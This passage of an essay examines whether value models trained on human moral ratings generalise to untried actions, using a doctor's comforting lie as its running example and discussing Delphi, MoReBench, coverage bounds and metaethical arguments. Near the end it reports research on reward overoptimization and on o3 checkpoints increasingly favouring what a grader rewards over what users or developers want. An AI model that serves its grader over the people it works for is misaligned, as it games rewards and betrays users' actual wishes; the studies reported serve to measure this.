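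The data can cover an untried action well if they cover its features. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a coverage coefficient that is never larger than the greatest frequency ratio (our B) and may be much smaller. For example, if the additive model is right, separate ratings of each feature are enough to cover the combination.

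When a value model learns from comparisons, the data must cover differences between the features of the options compared. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) makes this a condition of its guarantees, because the scores have to be estimated from those differences. If raters saw thousands of lies but only compared lies with lies and honest answers with honest answers, the data would contain no information about how much deception counts against an action.

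Learning can still be possible when coverage is poor, but it takes more comparisons. Kim, Yun and colleagues prove that if we can use only comparisons collected in advance, the error in the worst case shrinks no faster than √(C/n), where C is the coverage coefficient and n is the number of comparisons. If C is 100 times as large, we need 100 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. They also show that collecting new comparisons in rounds, each on answers from the latest version of the model, is much more efficient because each round improves coverage for the next. Both results assume that the Bradley–Terry formula is correct and that true scores are a weighted sum of known features.

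*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) goes further and steers new comparisons towards features that earlier ones covered poorly. This might well lead someone to ask raters about the doctor's lie. But then the lie would no longer be an untried action, and we wouldn't need to infer the raters' verdict from other cases.

If we can't collect more ratings, we can be pessimistic, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes as choosing the option with the highest lower confidence bound. Suppose a model scores honest comfort at 3 with a margin of 0.5, and the doctor's lie at 3.5 with a margin of 4. The lower bounds are 2.5 and −0.5, so a pessimistic chooser picks honest comfort. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an advantage of pessimism is that the data need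 to cover only the situations and actions that a good policy would lead to.

Choosing pessimistically is sensible and reduces the optimizer's curse, but it doesn't show whether the untried action is wrong. A pessimistic chooser would also reject a new and better way of comforting patients honestly, because nobody had rated it. The margins also depend on which functions we allow. With many ratings, the margin for the lie will be small if we allow only additive models and huge if we allow an interaction. So a narrow margin may result only from assuming there is no interaction.

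### Intervals, ensembles and abstention

Conformal prediction gives a margin of error without restricting the class of functions. Developers hold back, say, 99 rated cases from training and record how far the model's score is from the rating in each. If a new case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. If that recorded error is 1.2 and the model scores a new case at −2, the interval runs from −3.2 to −0.8.

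The calculation works for any model, but it requires exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. Shafer, who co-wrote a tutorial on the method, points out that the data sets used in machine learning usually fail tests of exchangeability. The 95% is also an average over all cases, so if deceptions made up 5% of cases, intervals that always contained the rating for honest conversations and never did for deceptions would meet the standard.

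An ensemble is a group of models trained on different samples of the ratings or from different starting points. As with reward models built on different language models, disagreement about the doctor's lie is easier to interpret than agreement. The members of an ensemble of additive models would all give the lie a score near +1. In the refugee simulation, Bastani and colleagues also tried refitting the model on many resamples of the data, and its estimates still showed large, stable gains that weren't there.

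A value model can also abstain, or give no verdict, when its uncertainty is too high. Suppose it makes 50 errors in 1,000 test cases, and 40 of them are among the 100 cases with the highest uncertainty. If it abstains on those 100, it makes 10 errors in the other 900, or about 1.1%. Developers can check this rate on fresh cases from the same distribution. Abstaining may be the best response to the doctor's lie, but the model has to detect that the case is unusual. If it classifies the lie as ordinary reassurance, it will give a confident score instead of abstaining.

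### Is reliability the right standard?

Even where the guarantees hold, the philosopher Michael Strevens doubts that they justify beliefs. He says that, on the view he is criticising, we can't tell a traveller about to board a plane that there is good reason to believe our theory of aerodynamics, only that we reached it by a method that will eventually get to the truth. Harman and Kulkarni reply that the data and the features of a new case together provide evidence for a particular classification of it.

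Their reply seems right for a case with nothing to set it apart. If a model is right about 95% of cases like this one, that is a reason to expect it to be right here. But it is unclear which cases count as "like this one". Suppose the model is right about 98% of reassurances and 60% of deceptions, and the doctor's lie is both. Shafer raises the same problem about jurors, since the opposing lawyers will each suggest a different series of past cases that the present one belongs to. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Shafer thinks machine learning offers no help in solving it.

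Another critic, Paul Thagard, thinks reliability is too narrow a goal. Thagard could reliably conclude that everything in his study weighs less than 100 kilograms, but there would be little point. He wants inductive methods to produce useful conclusions and to help us understand why things happen. A value model that correctly predicts that people would condemn the doctor's lie might not help anyone see what is wrong with it. Harman and Kulkarni answer that they never meant their theory to cover all inductive reasoning, and that we could choose the class of rules with understanding in mind.

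Seeking accurate predictions can even conflict with seeking the true rule. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson explain that when data are limited, the methods Harman and Kulkarni favour will often choose a rule that is simpler than the true one, even if we know how complex the true one is. The simpler rule predicts better because we have less to estimate. With few ratings, an additive model might therefore predict people's verdicts better than a model with an interaction, even if deception and distress do interact. We could then have good reason to trust the additive model's scores on ordinary conversations without having any reason to believe that deception and distress simply add up when a doctor lies to a dying patient.

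## How trained models have performed on new moral cases

When new cases differ from the rated ones, we may have no guarantee about a model's errors, but we can still test the model and count them. One of the fullest tests involves Delphi, which researchers released in October 2021 with a website where anyone could type in an action and get a moral verdict. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers built Delphi, how often people agreed with it and where it failed. Although current chatbots are far more capable, Delphi's training data are public, so we can say something about how much its new cases differed from the rated ones.

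### What Delphi learned from

Delphi is built on T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Jiang and colleagues took a version that already had extra training on common-sense questions and trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, made mostly by educated white crowdworkers in the United States. For each situation, Delphi gives a label (good, discretionary or bad) and a short comment such as "it's rude". If we count the labels as 1, 0 and −1, Delphi is a value model with a three-point scale.

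The researchers combined four existing datasets and used templates to get several examples out of one judgement, so the 1.7 million judgements aren't all separate opinions. For instance, they took "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and added a second example, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with an answer that rejects it. They also attached situations and intentions to actions, and turned statements into questions.

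Delphi's accuracy was 92.8% on 1,000 "unseen" situations, which were examples from the Norm Bank that had been kept out of training. Their wording was new to Delphi, but they came from the same collections as the training examples, so most were probably near cases or familiar combinations. Three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. It is easier to find an answer plausible than to arrive at it independently, so the figure may slightly overstate Delphi's accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample of 1,000 puts the true rate within about 4 percentage points of this figure with 95% confidence, but only for situations drawn in the same way.

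OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2% on the same task, or 82.8% with some worked examples in its prompt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 79.4% and 79.5% without examples. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training doesn't fully equip a model to predict people's moral judgements. That may have been true of those models, but the comparison was uneven. Delphi had learned from a huge number of answers in the required style, and GPT-3 improved greatly with just some examples in its prompt. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about today's models.

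Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on only 0.1% of its rated examples, or fewer than 2,000. Training on the full set raised accuracy to 93.2%, which roughly halved the errors. Much of what Delphi used to judge cases similar to its rated examples must therefore have come from its earlier training on text.

### Bears, libraries and genocide

The researchers tested Delphi on new combinations of familiar features by writing 259 situations that add context to simple actions. Delphi's verdict was "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. When added context changed people's verdicts, Delphi's always changed in the same direction, and 74.5% of the time by the same amount. Delphi's accuracy on this set was 16.1% higher than GPT-3's.

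These results measure agreement with raters. They are good evidence that a model can predict approval for combinations it hasn't seen, but weaker evidence that Delphi had learned how features interact. A model that just adds up the weights of separate features would give all three verdicts about the bear if saving a child outweighed killing the bear and pleasing a child didn't. The doctor's lie is harder to explain this way because deception and distress may interact.

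Training on ratings of combinations made Delphi more accurate. The researchers trained one version only on simple descriptions, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included combinations, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The version trained on the mixture was 89.7% accurate and the other was 87.1% accurate, even though the mixture was one seventh the size. We would expect this if ratings of separate features leave something out, though they left out little on these test cases.

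Delphi did worse on combinations that few people would think of rating. Jiang and colleagues give the example of "performing genocide if it creates jobs", where people can easily see that the harm far outweighs the benefit. They say that Delphi sometimes got such questions wrong when people rarely would, and that the Norm Bank contained too few trade-offs of this kind. This weakness was not apparent from Delphi's high average score on ordinary situations.

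The researchers also tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the 8,094 sentences. The rate was about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the sentences said that people *should* have the right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. One explanation is that "have the right" can be read as a factual claim, and in some places poor people have rights in law but not in practice.

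The researchers then collected corrections to about 78,000 questions from visitors to the website, many of them about race or gender, and retrained the model. This cut the two rates to 0.7% and 0.1%. The corrections added ratings where they were missing, so many untried cases became similar to rated ones. The researchers also tried combining Delphi with written principles.

Delphi's accuracy was uneven on customs from other cultures. It labelled kissing on the cheek as a greeting "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, but it also labelled eating with the left hand "normal" in India, where people consider it unclean. The action was familiar, but the ratings didn't cover its meaning in India, presumably because American raters had little reason to mention it.

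### Did Delphi have principles?

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, reason that if Delphi can generalise to unseen situations, it must have learned some general principles. They tried to identify those principles by adapting questionnaires that psychologists use on people. Because Delphi was sensitive to wording, they worded many of the statements in several ways and averaged the results.

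Delphi's answers gave more weight to personal autonomy than to community or religion, and more to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. Its answers agreed with every item about treating everyone's welfare as equally important, and with none that accepted harming someone for a greater good. These views resemble those of young, educated, liberal Americans, who probably supplied many of the ratings.

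Delphi's verdicts on particular cases mostly followed a principle against harming one person to help others, as they should if it had learned that principle. Fraser and colleagues gave it eight stories in which someone could sacrifice one person to save the rest, and it rated the sacrifice wrong in all eight. It also rated it wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway streetcar that would otherwise kill five people. But it rated it acceptable to pull a switch to divert the streetcar onto a track where it would kill one. Many people make the same distinction, so the switch verdict may predict people's verdicts well even though it departs from the principle.

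Other Delphi results are harder to excuse. Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi 16 stories about odd but harmless behaviour, such as a man putting ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. People in an earlier study had rated the behaviour 0.2 on average on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4, but Delphi labelled 11 of the 16 "wrong". It also rejected both the claim that following a society's traditions can never be wrong and the claim that following them may be wrong, although the second is roughly the negation of the first.

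Some of the inconsistency may come from unfamiliar wording, because the questionnaires used abstract statements and the Norm Bank describes everyday situations. But even without that inconsistency, it is doubtful that generalising to new cases shows a model has learned principles. A model can give sensible verdicts on new cases by using thousands of small similarities that nobody could state as a principle, a possibility that the philosopher Marcello Guarini had earlier explored with small neural networks. Fraser and colleagues found a pattern in Delphi's verdicts that a short principle describes fairly well, with exceptions.

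### Prediction or prescription?

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) object to the whole approach. They argue that even if Delphi generalised perfectly, we could expect it only to reproduce the judgements of the population that supplied its data. They compare this with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close, and someone could check it by weighing the ox. No such measurement can check the average moral judgement, and the majority can be wrong, as Talat and colleagues think it is in parts of Europe where most people hold anti-Roma views.

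Jiang and colleagues largely accept this. They present Delphi as a model of what certain people think, and say they released the data without endorsing its judgements. They defend learning from cases by citing John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for patterns in people's judgements of particular cases. But they add that Rawls later wanted principles of justice to correct those judgements, and that Delphi learns from judgements without correcting them in this way.

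Talat and colleagues argue that calling the model descriptive isn't enough, because someone who types in an action and reads "it's wrong" has received a prescription, whatever the developers intended. Delphi's wording omits the raters, which turns a claim about what they approve of ("most of our raters would call this wrong") into a claim about what is right. Jiang and colleagues reply only that Delphi isn't ready to guide people's decisions, and that society should debate whether a successor ever could.

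Talat and colleagues also complain that some of Delphi's verdicts aren't moral at all. Its verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sensible health advice. Jiang and colleagues say they deliberately included many kinds of social judgement because recent work in moral psychology finds no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. That reason might excuse the verdicts on salad if people had agreed with them, but it doesn't cover the soy milk verdict, because an allergy is neither a moral matter nor a convention.

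The two sides disagree most about consensus. Talat and colleagues argue that societies improve their ethics through dissent, as when they abolished slavery, and that people can't debate with an average. The 2025 paper, which responds to a later version of the critique (*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, 2022), cites evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that people's moral systems have much in common. If so, a model trained in one country might predict approval in another better than feared, but widely shared judgements could still be wrong.

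### Cases whose moral features are not pointed out

Delphi's test situations contained little besides the morally relevant details. In "Helping a friend spread fake news", for example, almost every word is relevant to the verdict. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical abilities of language models and found that this is normal. By their count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information from which to extract the relevant details. 75% of the papers compared models' answers with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' or experts' verdicts, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

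The deception is explicit in the description "A doctor lies to a dying patient", but in a transcript of the visit, the only evidence of it might be a scan result near the beginning and "the treatment is working" near the end. A model would have to connect the two before any weight it had learned for deception could affect its score.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, ran two experiments to see how much difference this makes. In each one, they gave 12 short stories to six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models had to pick out the morally relevant features, weight them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. People without philosophical training answered the same questions. In each experiment, nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers, but they were not asked which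 verdict was correct.

The first experiment used stories from published datasets. The models did at least as well as people on every question, and GPT-4o did best at identifying relevant features. For the second, the researchers took new stories from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded language and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features, and the other three did about as well as people.

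Kilov and colleagues report the results as gaps in Bradley–Terry scores, which the formula given earlier converts to probabilities. The differences are real but modest. GPT-4o's lead of 0.33 in the first experiment means that assessors would prefer its list of features to a person's about 58% of the time. Claude's score fell from 0.14 above people's to 0.35 below, which lowers its chance of being preferred from about 53% to 41%.

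Some of the change may also have other causes. Most assessors in the first experiment lived in North America, while 73% of those in the second lived in the United Kingdom. The researchers themselves picked the best of several human answers for each story. Style could have mattered too, since people and language models write differently. In the second experiment, professional philosophers' answers did no better than other people's. Perhaps philosophers have no special skill at this, or the assessors couldn't recognise it.

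The new stories involve ordinary dealings between people, so morally they are near cases or new combinations. The hard part was finding the familiar features. The experiments measure more than agreement on a verdict, but they still measure what moral reasoning raters like.

The six models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well detect more. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the best current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person and seem to have the perception that earlier ones lacked. That is an informed impression rather than a measurement, but the 2025 results don't establish a limit on what language models can do.

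### The right answer for the right reasons

A model could also pick the right verdict while relying on the wrong features. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) distinguish "moral performance", which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from "moral competence", which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The two are hard to tell apart because a good imitation of moral reasoning can look just like the real thing. They call this the facsimile problem.

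The basis for a model's score matters when the model is applied to untried actions. Suppose two models give a doctor's lie the same low score, one because the patient is deceived and the other because the transcript mentions cancer. They would disagree about the next honest conversation with a cancer patient. Haas and colleagues think evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, according to an article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works.

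Their paper, published in *Nature*, proposes tests but reports no results from them. They want both adversarial tests, which try to expose imitation, and confirmatory tests, which look for evidence of competence. For the doctor's lie, one could change only the scan result, so that "the treatment is working" becomes true, and see whether the score rises. One could then restore the result and change the colour of the curtains, which should not affect the score. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 study that did something like this with older models and flipped their verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content.

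Another approach is to grade the reasoning itself. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, some in which a person asks for advice and others in which an AI system must act on its own. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote criteria for good reasoning about each dilemma, such as naming a particular consideration or weighing it against another. The 23,018 criteria are weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and its judgements agree fairly well with those of human experts, scoring about 76 out of 100 on a standard measure.

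To test whether *MoReBench* favours a particular verdict, the researchers had experts write high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The average scores were almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. So the benchmark relies on agreement with experts about how to think, but doesn't measure agreement on what to do.

The researchers graded the intermediate reasoning of 14 models from 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. On average, the models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 52.7% of those about identifying relevant considerations, and 47.9% of those about integrating considerations logically. Judging the doctor's lie is closest to the last of these tasks, because it requires deciding how deception and distress bear on each other. Scores on mathematics and coding tests did not predict how well a model did.

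The ranking of individual models is less informative. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B satisfied 65.1% of the logical criteria and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only 26.9%, but developers such as Google tend to publish only a summary of a model's reasoning, which may omit steps that would have earned points. Within several families, smaller models did better than larger ones. The researchers suspect this is because the smaller models write out more of their thinking.

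Most of these dilemmas combine familiar considerations, though some of those about AI systems are less familiar. In one, a research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children, and few people have ever rated the conduct of an agent like that. But *MoReBench* doesn't separate dilemmas by how much they differ from a model's training data, and for most of these models, nobody outside the company knows what that data contains. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* adds that benchmarks define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions about the same abilities.

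### Reward models away from their training data

Developers use reward models to choose or shape answers, which is a harder test of the models than scoring a fixed list of cases. In the classic experiment, from the 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly. As they searched harder, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold model's score rose and then fell.

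When the search consists of generating n answers and keeping the top scorer, they found that the gold score (relative to where it started) follows a simple curve:

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the search moves from the language model's usual answers, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the score would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to searching about 1,400 answers per question. Searching more would make the chosen answer worse. Larger reward models and more training data improved the results.

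The selection effect described earlier explains part of the gap between the two scores, but selecting among equally reliable scores wouldn't make the gold score fall, so the search must also have reached answers on which the smaller models were less reliable. These answers probably began as near cases and became stranger as the search went on. The experiment measured agreement with another model that stood in for raters, and the models it tested are now several years old.

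Newer tests change the data instead of searching harder. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used new questions from people, and reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower than on its predecessor. But they usually had to pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two, so random guessing would score 25% instead of 50%. We therefore can't attribute the whole drop to unfamiliar questions. The experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, described earlier, avoids this problem because it used the same test for every model, and the drop there was much smaller.

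A model trained on moral judgements can do well on another kind of task if it is given a few examples. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi a little training on one collection of hateful posts and tested it on another, where the hatred was often implicit. It beat the best comparison model by 8.51% in one test and 1.31% in another. When they gave it 100 examples of each of several tasks based on ideas such as justice and utilitarianism, its accuracy was between 2.5% and 100.9% higher than that of comparison models, in relative terms. A doubling could still mean a rise from 20% to 40%. These tests measure agreement with labels. They suggest that learning from moral judgements gives a model features that are useful for other tasks, though Delphi still needed examples to learn how to use them.

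A model trained with the help of a reward model can fail in a different way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions favoured what the grader would reward more than the earlier ones did.

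The conflict between grader and users was a new combination, and the experiment measured whose wishes the model followed rather than how well it predicted anyone's ratings. Ordinary tests of agreement can't show whose wishes a model follows. If a grader and a patient want the same thing in every training conversation, a chatbot that serves the patient will give the same answers and earn the same scores as one that serves the grader. Their answers would differ when a dying patient wants the truth and the grader rewards reassurance.

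## Whether human ratings are evidence about right and wrong

Suppose a value model had none of these faults and always predicted raters' verdicts correctly, even on untried actions. If it gave the doctor's lie a low score, we could be certain that raters would disapprove of it, but we would still need a reason to believe that the lie is wrong.

### The gap between "is" and "ought"

Hume pointed out in 1740 that claims about what is the case don't entail claims about what ought to be. "95% of raters condemn this lie" is a claim about raters, and someone could accept it, even if the figure were 100%, and still deny without contradiction that the lie is wrong.

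Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare set out a sceptical argument that starts from gaps of this kind. In the moral case, the premises are that we can know moral claims only by inferring them from non-moral ones, that non-moral claims never entail moral ones, and that an inference is no good unless its premises entail its conclusion. If all three are true, nobody knows anything about right and wrong. But a parallel argument would show that nobody knows there is a chair in the room, because our experiences don't entail that there is one. So at least one premise is probably false. Perhaps we know some moral claims directly, as when we see that people are behaving atrociously. Perhaps some non-moral claims do entail moral ones, for instance if "kicking cats is wrong" just means something about the pain it causes. Or perhaps premises can support a conclusion without entailing it.

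Anyone who uses a value model already accepts that last possibility, because ratings of old actions don't entail what raters would say about a new one. The lack of entailment is therefore a weak objection on its own. (The philosopher Declan Smithies rejects the gap altogether, as a later section explains.) The important question is whether people's disapproval of an action makes it more probable that the action is wrong.

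### Harman's burning cat

In his 1977 chapter *Ethics and observation*, Gilbert Harman gave a reason to doubt this. He asks whether we can test moral principles as scientists test theirs, and considers the principle that we should always save five people rather than one. It gives the right answer when a doctor can save either one badly injured patient or five others, but a terrible answer when a doctor could save five patients by cutting up a healthy one for organs. Harman notes that we have only compared the principle with our feelings about an imagined case, even though we seem to have tested and refuted it.

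Harman then considers a real observation. You round a corner, see some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and immediately see that what they are doing is wrong. He compares this with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave visible tracks, and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton, which caused the trail. If the physicist's training and expectations explained the thought equally well without a proton, the thought would not be evidence of one. To explain your thought about the cat, we need to mention the children, the fire and your moral outlook, but we don't seem to need the fact that burning the cat is wrong. Harman concludes that your judgement seems to be "only evidence about you and your moral sensibility".

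Harman accepts that people can see that something is wrong. McGrath (2025) points out in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?* that Harman even allows that such observations can confirm moral theories. But he distinguishes what you observe, that the act is wrong, from the event of your thinking so. If the act is wrong, that is evidence for the principle that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong, but your thinking it wrong is not evidence in the same way, because the principle doesn't seem to help explain why you had the thought.

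A value model's training data record only that a rater called an action wrong, not that it was wrong. If Harman is right, the raters' moral outlook and the non-moral facts explain the ratings, and the ratings explain the model's score, without the action's wrongness playing any part. A model could then predict raters perfectly even if their moral outlook were badly mistaken.

### Would people have judged differently?

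Nicholas Sturgeon's reply starts from a test of relevance, which a handout for MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* sets out. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have obtained even if the assumption had been false. The test here is whether you would still have thought the children were acting wrongly if they hadn't been. Because moral properties supervene on non-moral ones, the children would have had to be doing something else for their act not to be wrong. *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* (Cline 2015) uses the example of pouring water on the cat to clean its fur. You wouldn't have condemned that, so the wrongness of the actual act seems relevant to your judgement.

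Sturgeon thinks moral facts also help explain people's actions. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021) gives the example of slavery, which was very old but first met widespread opposition in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Sturgeon thinks this was partly because slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America.

Some judgements fail Sturgeon's test. Someone who hates children and assumes they are always misbehaving would have condemned them even if they had been washing the cat. We can apply the test to raters by changing the scan result so that "the treatment is working" is true. If they didn't then rate the doctor more highly, we would have little reason to trust their ratings.

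But Harman may have been asking whether you would still have condemned burning the cat if it hadn't been wrong, but the children, the petrol and the fire had been exactly the same. Presumably you would have. Sturgeon accepts this but thinks the same is true of physics. If the physicist's theory were badly mistaken and such trails didn't indicate protons, the physicist would still have "seen" a proton. According to Cline, Sturgeon objects that Harman's contrast works only if we assume that the physicist's theory is roughly true and that our moral views are not.

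This seems a fair answer to someone who doubts all moral judgement, but it helps little with the doctor's lie. It shows that people's judgements can depend on what makes actions wrong, provided that their moral views are roughly right. Hardly anyone doubts that they are right about burning cats, but we want to know whether they are right about kind lies to dying patients. If sparing a dying patient distress does justify the lie, raters who think deception is always wrong would still give it the same low ratings. Changing the scan result would show that they respond to deception, but not that deception makes this action wrong.

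Another objection is that non-moral facts explain everything that moral facts are supposed to explain. According to Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, people who think moral facts are not part of the natural world will say that racism, paranoia and megalomania explain what Hitler did, and that "depravity" just points to these traits. Further lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare suggest a reply on Sturgeon's behalf, which is that if a pigeon pecks at a crimson dot, the dot's being crimson is enough to explain the peck, but it doesn't follow that its being red was irrelevant. Cline adds that if we rejected every property whose explanatory role a lower-level property could fill, we would have to reject beliefs and desires too.

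### Evidence that a claim doesn't explain

Both sides of this dispute look for moral facts that explain observations. McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, thinks we can settle whether observations are evidence for moral claims without finding such facts, if we give up the idea that evidence confirms a claim only when the claim explains the evidence. A simple counterexample to that idea is that Smith staying out in the sun all day is evidence that Smith will be sunburnt tomorrow, but the sunburn doesn't explain why Smith stayed out. McGrath concludes that observations can confirm moral claims even if moral facts cause nothing and we can also know them a priori.

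Phillips (2020), reviewing McGrath's *Moral Knowledge*, describes the book's main kind of example. You believe that some behaviour is seriously wrong. You also believe that a certain person is morally upright and would not regularly do anything seriously wrong. Then you discover that this person regularly behaves that way. You might reasonably become less confident that the behaviour is wrong, although you have learned only a non-moral fact about what somebody does.

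Suppose you are 80% confident that telling comforting lies to dying patients is wrong. You are also 90% confident that a senior doctor is upright, and you treat the two questions as independent. You think an upright doctor has a 5% chance of regularly telling such lies if they are wrong, and a 40% chance if they aren't. For a doctor who isn't upright, the chance is 40% either way. You learn that this doctor regularly tells such lies.

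| Is the doctor upright? | Are the lies wrong? | Initial probability | Chance of regularly lying | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 |
| Yes | No | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.072 |
| No | Yes | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.032 |
| No | No | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.008 |

The products add up to 0.148, and those for the rows in which the lies are wrong add up to 0.068. Dividing the second sum by the first gives 0.46, so your confidence that the lies are wrong should fall from 80% to 46%. Your confidence that the doctor is upright should also fall, from 90% to 73%. The result depends heavily on the auxiliary belief about the doctor. If you had started 50% confident that the doctor was upright, your confidence that the lies are wrong would have fallen only to 69%.

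The blog post *Can Moral Beliefs be Supported by Observation?* (2020) discusses another of McGrath's cases. Ted believes that interracial marriage is wrong, and so expects it to cause divorce and social decline. When such marriages become common and turn out well, Ted has a reason to doubt that they are wrong, and this evidence has nothing to do with anyone's good character. Training a value model only on ratings doesn't give it this sort of evidence directly, though its raters may have observed some.

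The post objects that in both cases a background belief links the observation to the moral claim. If you already accept that whatever an upright person regularly does is probably not wrong, then of course watching an upright person can change your moral views. McGrath replies that scientists need background beliefs too, since no experiment supports atomic theory by itself. The post doubts that scientists' beliefs have to play quite the same role.

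Phillips has a related doubt about McGrath's term "direct confirmation". McGrath calls evidence indirect if it confirms a moral claim by confirming some non-moral fact that would make the claim true. Evidence that factory-farmed animals suffer, for instance, indirectly confirms that eating them is wrong. The evidence about the upright person doesn't confirm the moral claim in this way, so by McGrath's definition it is direct. Phillips accepts the argument but thinks the word "direct" could mislead, because the evidence bears on the moral claim only through the belief about the person.

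Ratings also depend on an auxiliary belief, which is that raters would be more likely to condemn the doctor's lie if it were wrong than if it weren't. If that is true, the fact that most of them condemn the lie makes it more probable that it is wrong. Someone who already has good reason to trust the raters' moral judgement can therefore treat their ratings as evidence. But Kornblith, in *Where Does Moral Knowledge Come From?*, points out that McGrath's examples start in the middle of our moral thinking, which is much the same complaint she makes about reflective equilibrium. You need to know a good deal about morality already to recognise an upright person. The examples don't explain how anyone could come to trust raters in the first place.

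### Can we measure moral reliability?

Sinhababu (2022), in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, tries to justify that trust without making any moral assumptions. In this argument, we first sort the psychological processes that produce beliefs, so that each has a predictable success rate, and measure what proportion of the beliefs from each process are true. We then adjust our confidence in a moral belief to match the success rate of the process that produced it. If a process is right 90% of the time and we have no other evidence, we should be about 90% confident in the beliefs it produces.

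We have no list of correct moral answers to check human ratings against, so Sinhababu proposes checking the process behind them on other subjects. One example is Ed, who has paid to have his head frozen after death in the hope that a future society will revive him. Ed admits that wishful thinking has misled him about sports, investing and love, but says it has never been wrong about frozen heads. Ed plainly shouldn't make that exception. But it was reasonable to trust Galileo's telescope about Jupiter's moons because it worked for distant objects on Earth. In 1676, long before any spacecraft could check the telescope's reliability in space, Ole Rømer used one to observe an eclipse of one of those moons. The resulting estimate of the speed of light was within 30% of the true figure.

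Contradictions provide another check. If two people hold inconsistent moral beliefs, at least one of them is wrong, even if we can't tell which. For example, if there is one correct answer about lying to the woman with cancer, at most 84% of the people Pugh and colleagues surveyed gave it. However, this check can only lower our opinion of a process, because even if everyone had agreed, they might all have been wrong.

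Sinhababu says that induction alone can bridge Hume's gap in this way. That is true only if the process that produces our moral beliefs also produces beliefs we can check, and works about equally well on both. It might not, since some psychologists suggest that the process by which we detect other people also leads us to believe in gods. If there are no gods, a process that is excellent at detecting people is useless for telling whether gods exist. Sinhababu mentions this example and replies that people who bet against induction because it might fail will lose more often than they win. That is good general advice, but the fact that raters reason well about other things is rather weak evidence that they are right about the doctor's lie. Error theorists, such as the philosopher John Mackie, think that nothing has moral properties and that we read our feelings into things, as when we think a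 disgusting fungus is foul in itself. They could hold this view and still accept everything we learn about raters' success on other subjects.

The method could also count against ratings. Sinhababu ends with a scenario in which introspection reliably tells us that pleasure is good, while emotional reactions produce all our other basic moral beliefs. Because people with different emotional dispositions contradict one another, even about genocide, we would have to distrust those other beliefs, which might well include a rater's condemnation of the doctor's lie. Sinhababu offers this psychology only as a hypothesis, so we can use the argument to test raters, but it doesn't show that they pass.

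### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Even if we knew that each rater was right in 70% of cases, how much we could learn from a majority would depend on whether the raters tend to make the same mistakes.

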